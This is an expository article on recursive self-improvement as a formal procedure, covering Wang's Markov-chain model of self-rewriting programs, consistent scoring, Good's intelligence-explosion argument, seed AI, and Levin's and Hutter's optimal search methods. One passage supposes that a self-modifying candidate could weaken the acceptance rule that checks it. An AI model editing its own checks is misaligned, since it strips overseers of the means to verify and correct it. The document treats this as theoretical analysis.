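# Recursive self-improvement as a formal procedure: algorithms that design better versions of themselves

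## Algorithms that design algorithms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a computer program's improvements to itself raise its ability to make further ones. An algorithm is a finite recipe for a computation, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run. Programs can look for better algorithms, and some already do part of this work. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine instructions and makes it faster in the process. A search procedure may try thousands of variants of a routine and keep the fastest. Such a program can also work on its own code, and if it succeeds, the next attempt starts from a better program. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about how far a series of such attempts could go.

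### A sorting tool applied to itself

Suppose a programmer writes a tool called the tuner that speeds up sorting routines, which put lists in order. Given a routine's source code, the tuner spends an hour trying small edits. After each one, it runs the old and new versions on a thousand test lists and keeps the edit if all the outputs match and the new version finishes sooner. When the hour is up, it returns the fastest version. The tuner itself uses a sorting routine to rank the versions it has tried by running time. The programmer gives the tuner its own source code, and it speeds up that routine, producing a second tuner that does the same work in slightly less time.

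The programmer can repeat this, but the gains run out. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, describes the same pattern for a compiler that works on its own code. He supposes a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and none after a few more, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. A shortage of easy gains is not the only reason to expect this pattern. Suppose that every edit the tuner keeps leaves the outputs unchanged, and that it stops after a fixed number of trials rather than after an hour. Then, given any routine, the second version returns the same result as the first, only faster. A hundred generations of self-tuning therefore achieve no more than running the original tuner a hundred times. If the one-hour limit is restored,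 the faster version can fit in more trials, which makes it better at improving routines, but only to a limited extent because it can still make only the same kinds of edit.

A larger gain would require changing how the tuner chooses edits. For instance, it might do better if it first tried the kinds of edit that had worked on earlier routines. But the tuner's own check would reject this change, because the changed tuner returns different routines from the old one. The programmer has to replace that check with one that gives both versions an hour on each of the same twenty sorting routines and keeps the version that returns the faster ones.

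The tuner in this example is an improver, a program that takes a program and an objective and returns a program meant to score higher on that objective. The objective, which much of the literature calls utility, is the function that measures how good an outcome or a program is; for a sorting routine it is speed. The new check scores the tuner by the quality of the programs it produces, and that score is the meta-objective. The version the programmer first wrote by hand is the seed program.

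All this is possible because a program is also data. The tuner's text is stored on disk as a string of symbols, so a program can open the file, copy it, change the copy and run it, even when the file holds its own text. A broken copy does no harm while the original is still running. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can also obtain its own text without reading a file. For every computable procedure Q that takes a program text and an input x, there is a program e whose result on x is Q(e, x), the result of running Q on e's own text and x. A programmer can therefore write "let s be my own source code" into the design of a program and be sure that a program fitting the design exists.

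### Learning, self-modification and recursive self-improvement

In ordinary machine learning, a program adjusts its parameters using a learning rule that stays fixed. A spam filter, for example, may store a number for each word and adjust these numbers, its parameters, after every message. After a million messages it sorts mail much better, but it still adjusts the numbers by the rule its programmers wrote.

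Self-modification means that a program changes its own code, for any purpose. Yampolskiy's examples are computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection and commercial software that scrambles its own code to hinder reverse engineering. These rewrites change the code but leave the underlying algorithm the same, so nothing improves. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system become better at finding improvements. This usually involves new code, but a change to parameters can also qualify. The line between code and parameters is partly a matter of convenience, since a neural network can in principle store its own learning rule in its weights and adjust it there.

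Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels: modification, improvement (or weak self-improvement) and recursive improvement (or strong self-improvement). The weak level includes genetic algorithms, which breed variants of a solution and select among them using a fixed measure of fitness. They may tune a program well, but they are unlikely to make it fundamentally more capable, and returns diminish once the easy improvements have been found. A system at the strong level improves its own ability to improve, and could replace its original algorithm with a quite different one several times. Adding hardware does not qualify, since a system that buys more memory can run larger jobs but is no better at improving itself. Yampolskiy writes that it would have to engineer a faster type of memory to meet the definition.

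Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. This builds a prediction into the definition. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, the process is recursive whether the gains grow or shrink, and mathematics and measurement are needed to determine which happens. "Improvement" also needs defining. For a program with a single task, it means using less time or memory, or making fewer errors. For general-purpose software, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is better until somebody chooses an objective.

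### The five parts of a procedure

In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018), Wenyi Wang, then at the University of British Columbia, describes the process in a few lines. It starts with a finite set of programs, each of which can generate programs, and a function S that scores each one, where lower is better. The current program, p, generates another program, p′. If p′ has the better score, it replaces p; otherwise, p stays. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping criterion.

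Almost any procedure for self-improvement has the same five parts, however different its machinery.

| Part | In the tuner | In Wang's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current program | the version now running | p |
| Source of candidates | small edits to its own text | p generates p′ |
| Objective | speed of the routines it returns | the score S |
| Acceptance rule | keep the version that returns faster routines | replace p if S(p′) < S(p) |
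| Budget of computing time | the hours that the programmer allows | one possible stopping criterion |

A candidate is a proposed replacement for the program now running. A candidate that meets the acceptance rule and takes over is a successor.

Wang's loop is recursive because the current program, p, generates the candidates to replace it. If a fixed outside generator supplied them, replacing p would not affect later candidates, and the loop would be an ordinary search for a good program. The score must also rank programs by their ability to generate good future programs, which Wang separates from their usefulness for anything else. For example, a program that sorts very well but writes poor successors should get a bad score.

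Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways to produce candidate programs. The first searches every string of source code up to some length and selects one that provably brings an improvement. This method is certain to find a superior program within that length if one exists and a proof is available, but it is hopelessly slow. The second relies on a system that knows enough science to design a candidate and test it. Yampolskiy thought this approach raised the field's fundamental open problem, which is whether any system, however able, can deliberately invent one more able than itself. He also separates direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the modifications, from indirect forms, where it works with people or other systems.

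The acceptance rule may rest on a score, a proof or a learned estimate. An evaluator (a test, a benchmark or a judge) supplies the score by estimating the objective. The tuner's objective covers every sorting routine it might be given, but its evaluator tries only twenty, so an edit that helps on those twenty and harms all the others would pass. Yampolskiy asks whether a recursive system could rewrite all of its own code or whether some parts, such as the code for its goals or its verification module, must stay fixed across generations. If edits can reach the acceptance rule, a candidate could weaken it.

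Searching for improvements takes time that a system could otherwise spend on its job. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* therefore includes the computing time used for learning in the objective itself. For example, a tuner that works for a year to save one second on a daily job needs 86,400 years to recover that time.

### Proofs and formal systems

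Testing a new sorting routine on a thousand lists leaves infinitely many lists untested. Only a proof can establish that the routine gives the right output on every list, and for a program to find or check the proof, the reasoning has to take place in a formal system. A formal system consists of a precise language for writing statements, a collection of starting statements (the axioms), and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. The axioms might describe how numbers add, or what each instruction of a computer does. A proof is a finite list of statements that ends with the theorem, where each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules.

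Checking a proof takes no insight, since a simple program can confirm that each line obeys the rules. Finding a proof is harder. A program can generate every possible list of statements, shortest first, and check each one, and it will eventually find a proof of the desired theorem if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and the lack of a result so far can't show whether there is a proof still to be found.

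A valid proof can also certify a harmful change if its axioms are wrong, for example because they misdescribe the computer. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has statements it can neither prove nor refute. A rule that accepts only proven improvements may therefore have to reject real ones that cannot be proven.

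### Four meanings of "optimal"

Papers on self-improving programs often describe a procedure as optimal, but the word has at least four different meanings in this literature. A procedure can be optimal in the weakest sense even if nobody could ever use it.

A procedure reaches the best program in a fixed, finite set if it eventually finds the program with the best score and then keeps it. This is the sense that fits Wang's definition. It does not cover programs outside the set, and the procedure may take a very long time to find the best one.

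A procedure is fastest up to a constant factor if, for inputs of any size, it never takes more than a fixed multiple of the running time of the quickest program for the problem. The multiple can be enormous. Yampolskiy warns that the usual notation for running times hides such constants, and that they can make the algorithm that looks faster in this notation slower in practice. For example, on an input of size n, a method that takes 1,000 × n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps, but only when n exceeds 1,000.

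A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its choice is the best provable one at that moment only in the sense that its axioms yield no proof that another available choice, including leaving the program alone and continuing to search, would be better. A better choice may still exist if the axioms are too weak to prove that it is better.

Regret is how much worse a learner does over a long series of decisions than if it had followed the best strategy in a comparison set from the start. Average regret vanishes if regret divided by the number of decisions shrinks towards zero. Total regret may still grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If every strategy in the comparison set is poor, a learner can have no regret and still perform badly.

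### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good brought the subject to wide attention with an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good began by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and defined it as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

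That sentence ends with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this condition, though a Gizmodo article about Good includes it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does little to settle whether his argument is sound.

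In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the step that Good left implicit. In his reconstruction, a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one that exceeds the best that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the result. Chalmers then states the argument as three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and if so, there will soon be AI at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of motivation, or active prevention. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity by which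 any two systems can be compared, and Chalmers grants that someone might deny this.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the improvement step can keep repeating. In *Self-Improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) replies that even if human intelligence is enough to create an artificial equal, and that equal can create another, it doesn't logically follow that either can improve itself without limit. Chalmers starts from a stronger position, with a machine that already exceeds its designers, but this advantage helps only if a better design exists and the machine can find it. Even an endless series of better machines can still stay below a limit. If each gain is half the one before, the total never reaches twice the first gain. Chalmers gets from a series of improvements to an explosion by relying on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate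 increase in the capacity to design the next system. Good's argument gives no independent reason to believe this thesis.

Good described what a machine of a certain ability could do, but gave no procedure. Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, tried to supply one in his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*. He argued that no small collection of algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Since improving the strategies is also a problem, there is no natural level at which to stop. He therefore proposed applying some initial strategies to themselves, in a system that can inspect and change all its relevant parts and is under evolutionary pressure to organise itself well.

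One of the thesis's two approaches drew on EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify rules of thumb. For the other, Schmidhuber implemented a small programming language that could refer to and extend itself. By his own account, the results were modest. They showed no concrete case of self-reference, and he judged the available computers clearly too weak to make one likely. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) counts the thesis as his first publication on learning to learn and traces a long line of work from it to the Gödel machine of 2003.

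Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) uses it for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky divides any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. Human culture grew at an accelerating rate because new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains stayed roughly the same. He calls such a process weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content directly increase the improver's intelligence. In his view, an optimizing compiler is neither, because it may make many improvements without changing the program's design.

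Yudkowsky did not expect a quick explosion from a simple core. A young seed AI would understand only small pieces of itself, and its programmers would have to supply clear measures of success for each piece. For a long time the programmers would do most of the work, and one improvement by the AI would only occasionally make another possible. He also rejected the argument that a seed AI would grow exponentially because human knowledge has. Human culture was built by an intelligence that was already powerful and stayed constant, whereas a seed AI would start with a very weak intelligence that changes as it goes, so the analogy sets neither a minimum for its early progress nor a maximum for its later progress.

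When Yampolskiy surveyed the field in 2015, he knew of no working software at his strong level. Current usage is looser. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the resulting systems help further. "Self" here means only that the process refers back to itself, and doesn't imply that the thing being improved has a lasting identity. Gains can come from better training data and division of labour among many AI systems, as well as from better code and designs. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops that still involve people are arguably already running, for example where software searches for better neural-network architectures or helps to lay out chips. Their narrowest sense of the term covers only code and designs, and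 is the closest to the tuner and to Wang's loop.

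## A minimal self-improvement procedure and why it converges

In Wang's loop, the current program p writes a candidate p′, and p′ takes over if it has the lower score. To make the loop easy to analyse, Wang assumes that what a program writes cannot depend on anything that happened before it took over. Each program in the finite set P then amounts to a fixed list of probabilities, one for each program in P that it might write. The mathematics is the same whether the program finds candidates by small edits, search or reasoning.

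With fixed probabilities, the loop is a Markov chain, a random process in which the chances of each next move depend only on the present state. The states here are the programs. In each step, the current program writes one candidate, and a comparison of their scores determines whether the candidate replaces it. Nothing can replace the program with the lowest score, so that program is an absorbing state, meaning the process never leaves it once it arrives.

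This simplification prevents programs from learning from failed attempts. A program in this model draws from the same list every time, whereas a programmer who has seen nine edits fail will try something different on the tenth attempt. Wang acknowledges that a general account should let programs use the whole history of the process, but leaves that extension to later work.

### The four-program example

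Wang illustrates the model with four programs, p1 to p4, whose scores are 1 to 4, where 1 is the best. Each row of the table gives one program's probabilities of writing each of the four.

| Current program | Writes p1 | Writes p2 | Writes p3 | Writes p4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| p2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| p3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

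Suppose the process starts at p3. It might first write p4, which scores worse, so p3 stays. Next, p3 writes p2, which replaces it. Then p2 writes p1, and the search is finished after three steps.

The average number of steps is easiest to find for p2, which writes p1 with probability 3/4. Otherwise it writes p3, which is rejected because of its score, and p2 tries again. An event with probability 3/4 takes 4/3 attempts on average, so the expected number of steps from p2 is 4/3.

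From p3, the first step always counts as one. With probability 1/4 it produces p1 and nothing remains to be done. With probability 1/4 it produces p2, from which another 4/3 steps remain on average. With probability 1/2 it produces p3 or p4, and the process is back where it started. If E3 is the expected number of steps from p3, then

E3 = 1 + (1/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 4/3) + (1/2 × E3),

which gives E3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. The same reasoning for p4 gives E4 = 1 + (0.58 × 4/3) + (0.42 × E4), so E4 is about 3.06.

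If p3 had to write every candidate itself, it would need 4 steps on average, because each attempt finds p1 with probability 1/4. Recursion cuts this by a third because p3 sometimes writes p2, which is three times as likely as p3 to write p1. The difference is greater for p4, which can never write p1 itself and would search forever without a successor.

Part of the saving comes from the acceptance rule. A process that started at p3 and adopted every program it wrote, better or worse, until p1 appeared would need about 3.09 steps. In this example, adopting new programs saves about 0.91 steps, and rejecting worse ones saves another 0.42.

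### Why the process reaches the best program

Every replacement lowers the score, so the process can never return to a program it has left, and in a set of n programs it can make at most n − 1 replacements. It can fail only by reaching a program that isn't the best but has no chance of writing one with a lower score. If every program except the best has a probability of at least q > 0 of writing a better one, each replacement takes at most 1/q steps on average. The process then reaches the best program with probability 1, in at most (n − 1)/q steps on average. Starting from p3 in the example, the chance of not having reached p1 after ten steps is about 0.2%.

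The same argument appears wherever a search keeps the best solution it has found. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) applies it to a search for molecules that retains the highest-scoring ones in each round, and adds up the time the search spends at each score level. However, keeping the best solution does not guarantee that the search will reach an optimum. *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) lists "fitness never decreases" and "the search reaches an optimum with probability 1" as separate assumptions. An acceptance rule can enforce the first, but the second also depends on what the programs can write.

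Convergence in this sense is a weak guarantee. A program that wrote a member of the set chosen uniformly at random each time would also eventually find the best one, after n attempts on average. Any case for recursive self-improvement has to rest on how quickly it finds the best program, which in Wang's model depends on the score.

### A score that is consistent with itself

The score is supposed to measure how good a program is at leading to the best program, and the expected number of steps is a natural measure of that. But the number of steps depends on the replacements the process makes, which depend on the scores. Wang therefore asks for a consistent score, meaning that if p has a higher score than p′, the process governed by that same score must need more steps on average from p than from p′.

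Read literally, this condition is too weak because it doesn't restrict ties. A score of 0 for the best program and 1 for all the others satisfies it, but under that score only the best program could replace another, and recursion would have no benefit. The condition has to hold in both directions, so that programs tie only if they need equally many steps. The score that Wang constructs meets this stronger condition.

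The construction resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes to a town by settling the distance of the nearest place first, then the next nearest, and so on. Wang gives the best program a score of 0 and every other program a score of infinity. Each round calculates how many steps every unsettled program would need if it could be replaced only by programs with settled scores. The program with the smallest number gets that number as its score.

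In the four-program example, only p1 is settled at first. The expected number of steps is 4/3 for p2, 4 for p3 and infinity for p4. The value for p2 is the lowest, so p2 is settled at 4/3. In the second round, p3 and p4 may also accept p2, which lowers their expected steps to 8/3 and 3.06, and p3 is settled at 8/3. In the last round, p4 stays at 3.06 because it never writes p3.

This procedure is sound only if a later round can't upset an earlier one. Wang proves by induction that the scores never decrease from one round to the next. Suppose a program r has just received its score S(r), and s is the next to be settled. In the round that settled r, s needed some number of steps E, and E was at least S(r), or s would have been chosen first. Now s may accept r as well. If s writes one of the previously settled programs with probability b, and r with probability q, its new expected number of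 steps is

(b × E + q × S(r)) / (b + q).

This is a weighted average of E and S(r), neither of which is below S(r), so it can't be below S(r) either. For p3, b and q are both 1/4, E is 4 and S(p2) is 4/3, which gives 8/3 as before. If s could not write any of the earlier programs, its score is S(r) + 1/q, which is higher than S(r). Accepting a program settled later would therefore never lower the score of one settled earlier, so the earlier scores remain correct.

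Wang's construction can also be read as a case of an older problem, the stochastic shortest path. A traveller on a network chooses an action at each node and moves to a random next node. Each step has a length, and the aim is to reach a target with the lowest expected total length. In Wang's procedure every step has length 1, and the choice is which candidates to accept. Vladimirsky (2007), in *Label-setting methods for Multimode Stochastic Shortest Path problems on graphs*, sets out conditions under which the equations for the expected length have exactly one solution. When every step has a positive length, the main condition is that some policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every starting point. Wang's set of programs meets this condition if some chain of rewrites leads from each program to the best one, regardless of the scores along the way.

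The constructed score is therefore also optimal, meaning that no other rule for accepting candidates reaches the target in fewer steps on average. Wang had guessed in an earlier course page, *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, that the consistent score "might be optimal and unique" but did not prove it. With the condition on ties added, the guess is right about the order in which the score ranks the programs.

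Most stochastic shortest path problems do not allow Dijkstra's shortcut. *Monotone Causality in Opportunistically Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Gaspard and Vladimirsky, 2023) explains that it is generally unclear in advance which node's value depends on which, so a computer has to pass over the whole network repeatedly. The shortcut works if the best policy only moves to nodes with a lower expected cost. An acceptance rule that refuses every worse candidate meets this condition.

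### Simulations with a million programs

Wang tested the procedure on random sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^20 (1,048,576) programs, with 10 repeats for each size. In each set, the process started from one program that wrote every member with equal probability. Each of the others could write only a random selection of programs, usually 10 to 100, with random probabilities.

The expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. A straight line fitted this relation with an R² of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit. Wang ran the process 100 times on one set of 2^20 programs, and every run found the best program. If the starting program had never been replaced, it would have needed 1,048,576 attempts on average to find the best one.

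That is a very large saving, but much of it probably comes from how Wang generated the programs. If each program can write about 55 others chosen at random, three rewrites can lead to about 166,000 programs and four to about nine million. Almost any program in a set of a million is therefore only a few rewrites from the best one, and the consistent score guides the process towards it. Real programs need not be connected like this, since a program that makes small edits mostly writes programs similar to itself. If the same million programs were arranged in a line, and each could write only itself or its better neighbour with equal probability, the process would need about two million steps from the far end.

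The programs in the simulation were also only lists of probabilities, with no actual code. Wang's measure counts the candidates written but not the time taken to write them, so a candidate that takes a year counts the same as one that takes a second.

### Obtaining the score

The logarithmic figure leaves out the time needed to compute the score, which is of the order of n log n + m, where n is the number of programs and m is the number of possible rewrites (pairs of a program and one it can write). In the largest simulated sets, m was nearly 59 million, while finding the best program by checking every one would have taken about a million checks. Wang acknowledges that computing the score takes longer than this exhaustive search. The construction also starts by giving the best program a score of 0, so that program must already be known. Wang has shown that a finite set contains a fast route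 to its best program and that a suitable score would reveal it. A practical system would need to estimate that score for one program at a time, without examining all the others.

Wang suggests scoring each program on design tasks whose results can be checked. A program could instead reason about its own future behaviour, including its rewrites, which would be more rigorous. Wang leaves open what happens when a practical score is biased, noisy or inconsistent.

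A plausible score can fail badly, as in this invented example, which is not from Wang's paper. Four programs are tested on a benchmark, and a candidate replaces the current program if it gets a higher result.

| Program | Benchmark result | What it writes | Expected steps to C under the consistent score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | B or D, equally often | 4 |
| B | 60% | C half the time, otherwise a copy of itself | 2 |
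| C | 95% | copies of itself | 0 |
| D | 80% | copies of itself | never arrives |

The process starts at A. Whenever A writes B, the process rejects it based on the benchmark, although B is the only route to C. Eventually A writes D, which replaces A and writes copies of itself forever, so the process never reaches C. With the consistent score, it would reject D, accept B and reach C after four steps on average. Anyone watching the benchmark would see the score rise from 70% to 80% and then plateau, and could easily conclude that nothing better existed.

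Systems that rewrite real code face the same difficulty. *Hyperagents* (2026) observes that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that edits itself, recursive improvement depends on better coders also being better at modifying themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues estimate a program's capacity for further improvement from the test results of its descendants.

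*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic acceptance rule that always gives a verdict can be right about every possible program. In the proof, a program succeeds if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate that obtains its own text and runs the acceptance rule on itself. It outputs 0 if the rule accepts it and 1 if the rule rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. This worst-case result doesn't rule out good rules for restricted kinds of program.

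Limiting the time for each test and the number of candidates removes the problem, because the rule can then run every candidate and compare the results. But the comparison covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which the rule picks a less capable successor at every step. With ten tasks, for example, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each successor answers one more task quickly and gets one more wrong. After five replacements, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. If these six programs are the whole set, the process has converged on the best of them by its own measure. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal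 the lost solutions.

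## Searching all programs for the fastest one

Wang's procedure needs a finite set of programs and a score that takes longer to compute than checking every program in the set. The mathematician Leonid Levin published a search in 1973 that needs neither. It covers every program in a given programming language and solves a problem as fast as the fastest of them, up to a constant factor.

### Levin's universal search

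Levin's search works on problems whose answers are easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but checking one takes a single pass over the lines. Factoring a large number and finding a proof of a theorem are problems of the same kind.

The search runs all programs side by side and checks everything they output until an answer passes. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal shares of the computing time. Instead, a program whose code is l bits long gets a fraction 2^−l of the time, so each extra bit halves its share. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program's code is the beginning of another's. For example, the codes 0, 10 and 11 get shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A program that runs forever doesn't hold up the others, because it uses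 only its own share.

An ordinary computer has to run the programs in turn, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes how. The search sets a limit T of 2 steps and runs each program for T × 2^−l steps, where l is the program's length in bits. It then doubles T and starts over with a new phase. When T reaches 8, a one-bit program gets four steps, a two-bit program gets two and a three-bit program gets one. No phase takes more than T steps in total, so a phase and all those before it take fewer than 2T.

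Suppose a 20-bit program finds a colouring in 1,000 steps, including the check. If all programs run side by side, it gets one of every 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, so the search needs about 1.05 billion steps. If they run in turn, the program finishes in the phase where T is 2^30, and all the phases together take at most about 2.1 billion steps. A 10-bit program that also took 1,000 steps would succeed after roughly a million steps, about a thousand times sooner. Chedid puts the slowdown from restarting at a factor of two, though it can approach four if a program narrowly fails to finish in one phase and has to start again in the next.

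The first program to succeed may not be the fastest, because shorter programs get more time. A 30-bit program that took 10 steps would need about 10.7 billion steps of search, ten times as many as the 20-bit program. Speed matters more on large inputs. If the 20-bit program takes n² steps on a network of n points and the 30-bit program takes n, the longer program succeeds first once n exceeds 1,024.

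The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the network. Levin could therefore state in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) that every problem of this kind has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term comparable to the length of the input. If some program can colour every colourable network in a time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size, then Levin's search already does too, even if nobody ever identifies that program. If a network has no colouring, the search never ends.

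### Hutter's theorem

Levin's search doesn't help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. For example, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter knew of no way to verify the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) that was faster than the best methods for multiplying them. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), he therefore replaced the check on each answer with a proof that the program is right on every input.

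The method starts from a specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it correctly. Three processes then run in parallel.

| Process | Share of time | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof search | 10% | Goes through all proofs in a formal system, shortest first. If a proof shows that a program p always gives the specified result within a time bound t, it puts p and t on a list. |
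| Bound calculation | 10% | Works out each listed bound for the current input and notes the program with the lowest. |
| Execution | 80% | Runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, choosing afresh each time, until a run finishes. |

The proof search automates both the design and the analysis of an algorithm, since it finds a program together with a guaranteed bound on its running time. The bounds let the method run one program at a time. Otherwise it would have to run all the proven programs side by side, as Levin's search does, and the best one would get only a small share of the computing time. A bound is often quick to calculate. For the standard way of multiplying two n × n matrices, it is 2n³, which a computer can evaluate in a few steps however long the multiplication takes.

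Hutter's theorem concerns any program p that provably meets the specification and has a provable time bound t_p. For every input x, the method takes at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p, its bound or the proofs in advance.

The factor of 5 comes from the doubling runs. Suppose the best program needs 1,024 steps. It narrowly fails to finish in the 1,024-step run and finishes in the 2,048-step run. By the end of that run, execution has used at most 4,095 steps, about four times 1,024. Execution gets only 80% of the computing time, so the whole method has used about five times 1,024. Hutter could lower the factor to just above 4 by giving execution a larger share, but this would make the constants larger. Schmidhuber reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter told him the factor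 can come arbitrarily close to 1.

Hutter used matrix multiplication to show how strong the guarantee is. Volker Strassen had found a method that multiplies two n × n matrices in a multiple of n^2.81 steps. If there is an algorithm that takes only d × n² log n steps, for some constant d, and a proof of its correctness and speed exists, then Hutter's method takes at most 5d × n² log n steps plus a constant, even though no one has discovered the faster algorithm. Hutter had used a precursor of the method in a time-bounded version of AIXI, his theoretical model of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment.

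### Why only programs with proofs count

No algorithm can always tell whether a program is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Sorting is an example. Given any program q, we can write a new program that first runs q and then sorts a list correctly. The new program is a correct sorting program only if q eventually stops. An algorithm that could always identify correct sorting programs could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A proof search avoids this problem because it looks only for programs that can be proved correct from its axioms.

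Hutter's theorem also appears to conflict with Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem, which shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, the second program might need only the square root of the number of steps the first takes, and a third only the square root of that. The series never ends, so no method can come within a factor of 5 of every program in it.

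Hutter's method is "fastest" only among programs that its formal system can prove correct and for which it can prove a time bound that is tight and quick to compute. This makes it consistent with Blum's theorem. When the method is applied to one of Blum's functions, the theorem implies that a far faster program exists. That program must lack either a proof of correctness or such a provable time bound, since otherwise Hutter's method would have nearly matched its speed. No algorithm can list the whole series of ever faster programs with proofs that they are correct.

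Hutter's own program is not among those the formal system can prove correct. It gives right answers only if the system never proves a false statement about a program, so a proof of its correctness inside the system would also prove the system consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Hutter can therefore prove the method correct only by reasoning from outside the system. He credits the observation to Peter van Emde Boas.

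### The size of the constants

The additive constant c_p accounts for the time taken by the proof search. If the shortest suitable proof is L bits long, the search may have to check nearly 2^(L+1) proofs, each taking time proportional to L². Hutter's bound on c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a multiple of L². A 1,000-bit proof is only 125 characters at eight bits per character, far too short for most proofs about real programs, yet it makes c_p about 10^309 steps even if the unknown multiple is 1. The other constant, d_p, is 40 × 2^m, where m is the combined length of the program and its time bound. If they fit into 200 bits, d_p is about 6 × 10^61.

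Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous", but an additive constant is less of a problem than Levin's multiplicative one because the method incurs it only once. The proof search doesn't depend on the input, so the method can save its progress and continue from there on the next problem instance. But the constant still delays the first answer, and Schmidhuber objects that constants above 2^500 "do not even make sense within this universe". In Levin's search, a 63-character program is enough to produce a constant that large.

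This objection dates from when the search was first introduced. Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose work had inspired the idea, found this kind of optimality too abstract and thought another result in the paper that introduced the search was more worth publishing.

Levin replies that the theory ignores constants, and that people wrongly infer from this that the constants must be enormous. He thinks human brains must contain a guessing method that is both general and efficient, because they evolved for jumping about in trees yet can prove difficult theorems. The size of the constant depends on how concisely the language expresses programs, since each wasted bit doubles the search time. He poses as an open question whether every algorithm for a problem such as three-colouring can be made ten times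 faster on some infinite set of inputs.

The argument from human ability is suggestive at best. As Levin points out, proofs of famous theorems are the collective work of many people who have read many papers. Their success shows that a search can be quick if it starts from the right knowledge, but not how long it would take without any. The choice of language has not settled the matter either. Levin once proposed a specific language and thought that its constant, measured in program length, would be at most several tens of bits, but even 30 extra bits would slow the search by a factor of a billion. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) observes that apparently nobody has since used this language for any practical or theoretical purpose.

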